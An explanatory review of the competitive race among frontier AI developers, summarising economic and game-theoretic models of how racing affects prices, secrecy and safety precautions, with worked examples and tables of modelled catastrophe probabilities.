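# The race among AI developers and its effects on prices, information sharing and safety

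## What the race is and how it could cause three kinds of harm

Several companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the policy research organisation RAND, require only that it can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. People may therefore disagree about whether a company has built AGI even if they agree about what its model can do.

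Competition becomes a race when reaching a result before rivals is worth more than reaching the same result later. Most competition is not a race. There is no "GDP race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, because economic growth has no end state that one country could reach first. Some people also dispute whether AI competition is a race, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that none of the four companies in its title has defined winning in a filing.

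Critics of the race commonly claim that it will lead developers to seek market power and charge more, to keep their findings secret, and to be less careful about safety. Each of these three claims involves a different mechanism, and one can be true while another is false.

### Who is racing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk's SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Five Little Pigs*. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot and Z.ai, both known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

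Anthropic's chief executive estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail by six to twelve months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The order also changes often. In July 2026 a Meta executive told staff that the company's next model had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model* predicted that OpenAI would retake the lead with its next release.

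Revenue is the most visible prize. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and in November it listed on the stock exchange at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors are paying for growth that has yet to happen, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the resulting pressure on both companies to keep producing better models. Much of Anthropic's spending is also aimed at future growth. Only 27 percent of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a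 mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Most of the rest went on training, research and free users.

Developers also compete for researchers, who can move to a rival and often hold shares. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company's listing was set to create thousands of paper millionaires. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. If he is right, competition for talent partly offsets the pressure to move fast.

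A lasting lead is the largest prize in the race and also the most doubtful. Technology investors have seen such leads before, and Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI's dominant façade* traces a winner-takes-all mindset to Microsoft's hold on operating systems in the 1990s, followed by Google's on search and Amazon's on e-commerce. AGI would add a mechanism that those companies lacked, because an AI that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could build the next one even faster. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking.

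Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal the leader's model. They write mainly about states, but these doubts apply equally to companies. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) adds a commercial reason for doubt, which is that power may lie with the cloud companies, since they profit whichever developer's model a customer runs.

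### Why each developer speeds up

Arms-race logic is the reasoning that one must speed up because a rival will, which gives the rival the same reason to speed up. In a small example from September 2026, OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, after seeing unconfirmed online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

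The usual model of this logic is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately and cannot hold each other to an agreement. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. The players are two developers, Alpha and Beta. Each cell lists Alpha's payoff first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

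| | Beta keeps a careful pace | Beta speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha keeps a careful pace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alpha speeds up** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Beta is careful, Alpha gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by speeding up. If Beta speeds up, Alpha gets 0 by being careful and 2 by speeding up. Alpha does better by speeding up in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so does Beta. They end with 2 each, although both would have had 3 if neither had sped up. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A developer that slows down by itself drops from 2 to 0, which is why many proposals for slowing AI development call for a common rule that limits every developer at once.

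The dilemma depends on the ranking of the four outcomes, which rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the benefit of being first outweighs the added danger. The second is the speed-safety trade-off, which means that time, money or computing power spent on safety slows a developer down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states without qualification that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for its safety. If that were false, a developer would lose nothing by being careful, and there would be no dilemma.

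Abraham and colleagues, whose players are countries, turn the first assumption into an exact condition. Let W be the payoff to the winner and L the payoff to the loser, let x be the chance that a careful player still beats a hurried one (less than one half), and let c be the cost that both bear if either of them hurries. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (W − L) > c.

The left side is what a player gains, on average, by hurrying while its rival is careful. If W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. With a shared cost of 1, hurrying against a careful rival yields 7 and mutual care yields 6, so each player has a reason to hurry. With a shared cost of 3, hurrying yields only 5, and two careful players have no reason to change. Two hurried players have no reason to change either, because the shared cost applies in full as soon as one player hurries, so a second reckless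 player adds nothing to the danger. This is a strong simplification, and Abraham and colleagues list it among the things to alter in later work. The value of x matters as much as the stakes do. Later models call the related quantity decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, a player gains little from extra speed.

Several writers think the danger is large enough that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest between states a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, uses the name stag hunt for the same kind of game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing two payoffs in the table. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because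 of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lasting lead is uncertain. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, but it is still the better reply to a rival who races. Without assurance that the other side will hold back, fear can therefore still start a race that nobody wants.

Part of the harm that a developer's speed may cause falls on people outside the company, and the developer has no financial reason to take that part into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this part the hazard externality and separates it from the effect of competition. A company with no competitors would still have this reason to move too fast, so evidence that a developer was careless does not by itself show that the race made it careless.

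### The routes to higher prices, secrecy and weaker safety

Competition is normally expected to lower prices, because sellers undercut one another to win customers until little remains of the markup, the gap between what a product sells for and what it costs to supply. A prediction that the AI race will raise prices therefore needs a reason why AI would be different. The usual explanation has two stages. During the race, developers sell below cost to win users, and investors cover the losses. Once weaker rivals have run out of money and customers have built their work around one company's models, the survivors raise prices.

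The second stage requires few surviving developers, customers who cannot easily leave, and no newcomer ready to step in when prices rise. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, describes a world in which two or three dominant developers keep 90 percent of their revenue after the cost of running the models, which means charging ten times that cost. According to the same article, six or more frontier developers are increasingly likely, and margins should shrink as a result. Open-weight models also make it harder to raise prices, because a customer who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever its developer later charges.

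"Below cost" can also mean either below the cost of producing the model's output or below the total cost, including training. Developers bill most use of their models by the token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. Each token costs something to produce, but training the model costs far more. On the figures above, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers, so overall it was not selling below the computing cost of serving them. A company can cover that cost and still lose money because of training. OpenAI's cash outflow, which Világgazdaság says could reach $45 billion in 2026, therefore doesn't prove that its prices are below the cost of producing tokens. Low token prices are also weak evidence by themselves, because they fit ordinary competition as well as they fit the first stage of the price claim.

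The race could affect information sharing more directly. When a developer publishes a finding, its rivals get the result without paying for the research. The closer those rivals are, the more this may hurt the developer, which gives it reason to withhold whatever makes its models more capable. It may also leave unflattering test results out of the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks at release.

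Security is also a motive for secrecy. Anthropic plans to move more of its research onto restricted computers to protect what Mathur's report calls its "algorithmic secrets", and these restrictions keep out thieves who might misuse the model as well as competitors. Developers may be more willing to share safety research. Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and a developer loses little by sharing methods that don't make competing models stronger. Claims about how the race affects information sharing should therefore specify the kind of information.

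The third claim is that the race harms safety because being careful takes time. A developer must run tests, wait for the results, fix the problems they reveal and sometimes hold a model back. This work also uses computing power that could have trained the next model. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, their own written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Following it takes time and staff. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to such work. A six-week delay would halve a developer's three-month lead over a rival.

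But the trade-off may not hold in every case. Abraham and colleagues mention that a developer that hurries could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would stall it. Customers may pay for reliability, and courts may make carelessness expensive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the argument that safety research needs the newest models to study, so slowing down would delay some of that research too. They answer that fierce competition draws people and machines away from safety work, so less of it is done by the time models reach each new level of capability.

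The three harms depend on different conditions. Prices can stay high only if a developer gains a lead that rivals cannot close. Secrecy and haste require only that developers expect whoever finishes first to gain such a lead, because they will act on that expectation even if it turns out to be wrong. Fast imitation makes high markups harder to sustain, but it gives developers more reason to hide what they know.

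### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models two firms that can choose any speed from a full pause to an all-out race, and shows when racing is stable. It does not establish whether real firms resemble those two. Experiments record what people do in such a game, but they can test only what the experimenter varies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) varied the level of risk and kept the competition constant, so comparing its treatments cannot show how the same people would have behaved without a rival.

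Records of prices, publications and releases come from the AI industry itself, but they seldom show why a company acted, and nobody can observe the same company in a world without competitors. Races in other fields have known outcomes, though they involve different technology and laws. Testimony can reveal motives that leave no other trace, but witnesses usually have a stake in the answer. Amodei, for example, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in the same essay in which he presents his own company as a force against it.

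## Models of the choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of an AI race, and several later papers start from it. Teams compete to finish the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down by assumption. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

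A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival's AI succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Among companies, enmity is high when the winner takes nearly the whole market and low when the losers can still make good profits.

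### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the payoffs in a form from which one can derive, in a few lines, how careful the leader can be without losing the race.

If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level only by going down to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it on average. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

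(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race, which is Δ/e, or 1 if that ratio is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. The runner-up would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, which is worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, overtaking would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up and staying behind only 0.25, so the runner-up would try to overtake.

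So the leader's caution in this model depends on how far ahead it is of the next team, not on how capable it is. A highly capable team with an equally capable rival takes no precautions. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, they would take few precautions in this model.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions. When µ is close to 0, cutting precautions is almost the only way to get ahead. For µ = 1, and with all capabilities public, their formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

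| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 67% | 83% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk because it narrows the gap between the best team and the second best. With n teams, the average gap is µ/(n + 1), so when µ = 1 it is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety saves little time.

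As an exception, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is still higher with five teams (72 percent) than with two (56 percent). At µ = 6, it is lower with five teams (0.5 percent) than with two (2.1 percent). But the risk is already small by then, so this is little reason to expect extra teams to make a dangerous race safer.

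Enmity depends partly on how the winnings are divided, which a contract can change. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model, a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extremely large profit from AI. If the winner gives away half, and all developers value the causes that receive the money as highly as winning the profit themselves, an enmity of 1 has the effect of an enmity of 0.5. The lead of 0.2 then allows a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the developers think the causes are worthless, the promise has no effect. The promise must also be believable, but a company that has won such a race may be powerful enough to break it.

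### Who enters the race and why they stay in it

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, whereas Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would enter. They treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays to take part and only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of success rises with its own investment and falls with the other teams' investment. Each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money.

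Under these rules a team can invest until the total investment of all teams reaches a ceiling, which differs from team to team:

ceiling = a/c − b.

Here a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, c is now the cost of a unit of investment, and b is the difficulty of the research. For example, suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 1, and both have c = 0.1 and b = 1. If a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker, their ceilings are 4 and 3. The stronger team invests 4, which alone puts the total above the weaker team's ceiling, so the weaker team would lose money on any investment and stays out.

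The result depends on the stronger team's goal. If it maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it invests less, which lets the weaker team compete. In the example, the stronger team would invest 0.8 and the weaker team 2.2.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors will probably stay small, no more than about half a dozen, and that the danger may therefore be smaller than people assume. The second conclusion is poorly supported because, as Bova and colleagues point out, the teams in their model make no decision about safety. The link between few teams and little danger comes from Armstrong's model, where even two teams with maximal enmity face a 67 percent chance of disaster. Naudé and Dimitri also propose a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of dominance. They expect it to make each entrant invest more and so improve the quality of the research,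 but nothing in their model makes the extra money go to safety rather than speed. They acknowledge that the prize would also make AGI more likely to arrive and public control more urgent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

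They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

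In an invented example, AGI built at racing speed ends in catastrophe 60 percent of the time. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. The winner can then expect a loss of 20 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20), but a firm that drops out while a rival finishes can expect a loss of 60. This comparison holds only if the danger stays about the same when one firm leaves, which is more plausible with ten firms than with two, where leaving would end the race.

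Tan's *The Suicide Region* gets a similar result from a different type of model, in which countries choose when to act under uncertainty. Both countries hurry because the shared catastrophe does not affect either one's comparison between acting sooner and waiting. The standard theory of such choices predicts that they will wait.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because a firm that is not fighting for its position spends part of them on safety. Above it, they add to the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a race with many firms but more dangerous in a race with few.

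### How large the pressure to race could be

The models so far predict the direction of effects more than their size. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate the size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers pass through a takeoff period, which begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five percent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all three stood to gain.

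The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example of AI development at full speed, with half of all computing power used for capability research. In this example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in catastrophe.

Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also adds risk, because the world spends longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. It is measured in cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

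Gan uses the term "hurdle" for how valuable a month's delay must be before a developer accepts it, for example when one developer waits a month while its two rivals carry on.

A one-month delay reduces a developer's expected payoff in two ways. The payoff arrives a month later, which lowers its value by 0.25 percent at a discount rate (r) of 0.25 percent a month. The developer also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Gan measures how decisive a lead is with a number κ, set at 0.075, so that each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08 and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. If three developers are level and one falls a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. The prize is half of the industry's total potential gain (π = 0.5), and each surviving developer keeps an equal share of the other half, so the lower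 chance of winning reduces the developer's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent. The total reduction is about 2.75 percent.

In return, the industry's danger falls by only a third of what it would fall by if all three developers waited. So the developer will wait only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. For N developers the general formula is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

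With the numbers above, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, again about 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the danger falls by the full amount. The hurdle is then the discount rate, 0.25 percent. The hurdle for developers who race is 33 times as high, which leads them to reject many months of delay that would have left all of them better off.

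Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 7.5 from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from the hazard externality. The externality exists because a developer that slows down also protects its rivals' stakes but gets nothing in return. Gan counts only what developers could lose, so the common rule is the pace that the industry would choose for its own benefit. A rule that also counted the public's losses could be stricter, or looser if it included what people gain from having better AI sooner.

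These are the main results:

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
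| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figure of 0.06 percent is further from a complete halt than it looks, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. After 69 months it would have grown almost 2,900-fold, and 0.06 percent of that is more than the whole amount at the start. Investors might not pay for such growth if progress slowed to this pace. The last row seems more relevant to any rule that governments might agree on, and the probability of catastrophe in that row is still close to one half.

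The hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 percent with two to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. This calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers share it. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. A newcomer may then lead each developer to slow down a little, but total risk still rises in every case as the number of developers grows from one to five.

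The share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent that is due to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first, with the externality left in place, lowers the probability to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that feels only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much of it to make up for any loss, including the loss of its place in the contest. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent, but 39 and 91 percent are equally defensible. It is safer to say that the race would not be this fast without both forces.

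### What one careful developer achieves

Gan finds that if one of the three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule while the others remain free to choose, the two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction that the same cut would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut by one developer achieves about the same share of the reduction from a common rule. A developer that goes down to 10 percent on its own lowers the probability to 68 percent, and a common rule at that level lowers it to 52 percent.

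UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone may be better off.

Gan's formula suggests that when one of N developers in a level race slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps in any case. With two developers this threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio that Gan assumes, so the rivals do not react to a small step. With four it is 8, and the rivals speed up if the ratio is lower. A company that slows down to set an example is therefore relying on a ratio that nobody has measured in its market. Even a joint pledge would be unstable without enforcement, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

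### Which results survive other assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and some of them depend heavily on each other. Nobody has observed κ, which measures how decisive a lead is, so Gan assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research and calculates the κ that would make them do so. If the assumed danger is greater, a lead must be more decisive to produce the same choice.

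Gan's calculation cannot show how decisive leads are in the real market, because the answer changes with the assumed level of danger. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, a common rule still cuts it sharply, to 3.8 percent. But the racing hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65. The value of κ implied by the formula falls to about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.1.

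If the risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to push developers past the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain why they exceed it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but they show that a risk below 12 percent is not far-fetched.

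The length of the takeoff period matters less. With κ held at 0.075, the probability of catastrophe in a race is 77 percent if the period at full speed lasts 9 months and 66 percent if it lasts 36. A common rule brings it below 10 percent in both cases. Gan's finding that a race is much more dangerous than a common rule holds under these changes, but the figure of 69 months is less reliable.

Another weakness is that Gan fixes safety effort at 5 percent of computing power. Gan does this because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a developer free to choose would lose nothing by moving its customers' share into safety. The missing revenue also explains why four racing developers end up with no computing power for customers, which no real company could afford for long.

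Gan tests what happens when every developer must devote more computing power to safety. When the share is 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if developers did not respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the probability is 4 percent.

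A deeper objection is that both models assume a trade-off between speed and safety, so neither is evidence that the trade-off exists. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make firms pay for speed and safety out of one budget.

In Gan's less rigid version, whether delay reduces danger depends on how much developers learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. But Gan sets the rate of learning to match another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Someone who expects safety research to achieve little without newer models to study would reject that estimate and most of the case for waiting.

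*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that don't have to spend money or time on safety. Safety improves at a fixed rate, through outside research or better prepared institutions, however fast the firms develop. Danger begins when capability gets ahead of safety. An all-out race remains a stable outcome even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop. A race can therefore be dangerous even if no company skips tests to save time.

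Outside the models, the trade-off is plausible but less clear-cut. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", for example by losing market share while they run additional tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an opposing incentive. When cheap, unchecked AI output floods a market, customers cannot tell good from bad, and a company that can prove the quality of its product gains an advantage that is hard to copy. In Armstrong's terms, some precautions would then raise a team's score, and the trade-off would begin only after a company had done all the checking that customers pay for. The paper nevertheless predicts a race to release products faster than anyone can verify them, because companies can scale up AI work much more easily than human checking. Customers will also pay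 mainly for protection against failures that would hurt them in particular, so their demand may do little to prevent a catastrophe that hits everyone.

The most consistent result across these models is that a large reward for being first makes developers move faster, or take fewer precautions, than they would if they decided together. This holds whether safety comes out of a score, a budget or a stock of knowledge. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing also reduces the danger fairly consistently. In Armstrong's model it does so through lower enmity, and in Gan's, halving κ cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. More competitors mean more danger in most versions, with Armstrong's private-information case as the clear exception. How rivals react to one developer's restraint is much less certain.

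None of these models includes a price that a customer pays, so they cannot show how a race affects prices. Naudé and Dimitri set the prize at 1, and Gan warns that the model cannot show whether customers gain when a common rule frees computing power for their use. This is a serious omission given the papers' conclusions about mergers. Armstrong and colleagues want teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But the survivors of a race could raise their prices in a market with few developers. A merger that made AI safer might therefore make it more expensive, and these models cannot be used to compare the two effects.

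## Models of what rivals know about each other

The models in the previous section mostly assume that developers know each other's capabilities. In practice, a developer can see the AI systems its rivals have released but not the ones they are still training. Armstrong and colleagues solved their model with and without this knowledge and found that, over a wide range of assumptions, a race between hostile teams is more dangerous when each team knows how capable the others are. If that held generally, secrecy would make the race safer, and a rule forcing developers to reveal their progress could do harm.

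### Learning how close the race is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that the finding depends on how decisive a small lead is. They model two states building a dangerous technology, keeping Armstrong's payoffs and changing only the rule for winning. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a side that leads by d on this measure has odds of e^(m × d) to 1 of winning, where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as m rises without limit the rule approaches Armstrong's.

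In that limit, if capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, as before. If each side instead knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity. Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. The table applies both rules to a leader with a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Rival's capability | Leader's safety, capabilities public | Leader's safety, capabilities private |
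|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (far behind) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 (close behind) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A leader that learns its rival is far behind can take every precaution and still win, so the risk of disaster drops from 40 percent to zero. If it learns instead that the rival is close behind, it takes fewer precautions and the risk rises to 80 percent.

Which effect is larger on average depends partly on how much capabilities vary. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. If the range is 0 to 6, private capabilities are safer, with a risk of 2.1 percent compared with 8.1 percent for public ones. A race with public capabilities is dangerous when the two sides are close, which can happen between strong developers as well as weak ones. With private capabilities, the danger comes from weak developers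 winning, which happens only when their rivals are weak too, and such pairs quickly become rare as the range widens.

The other condition is high decisiveness. Suppose two developers are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Under Armstrong's rule, its chance of winning jumps from 50 to 100 percent. At m = 10 it rises to 73 percent, and at m = 1 to less than 53 percent. As decisiveness falls, developers who know they are level have much less reason to cut corners, so they quickly become more careful. Developers who don't know how close the race is adjust more slowly. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous only when m is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

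Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an upgrade of an existing one, and low when developers must search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, openness about capabilities is riskier if AGI comes from scaling up today's models than if it needs a discovery nobody can plan.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40, so openness would have removed much of the reason to hurry. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect because it revealed a close race, and the American government sped up its low-priority satellite programme.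 These cases show that governments react to news about a rival's progress, but they provide little evidence of how much safety either side gave up.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, whatever the developers know. Each developer's precautions still slow it down, but it now controls only part of the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the effect for developers who don't know even their own capability. If the winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.5, these developers take up to a quarter less care than when only the winner contributes to the risk.

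### Detecting a rival that speeds up

In all these models a developer chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Knowledge about a rival is then also useful because a firm can agree to hold back, and speed up again if it sees that its rival has not held back.

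In this model, safety improves at a fixed rate g, on a scale where a full pause is 0 and racing is 1. Danger begins when the more advanced firm's capability passes this rising safety threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed g to stay level with the threshold, which carries no risk. A disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's.

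The stable outcomes depend on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as a race starting from the threshold. The last column uses the paper's example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
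| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that racing brings. The rival's progress cancels part of the gain, so each firm's profit grows faster by only (1 − g)(α − β) when both race than when both pace. When the hazard is below this amount, the firms prefer that both race, and better information about each other has no effect.

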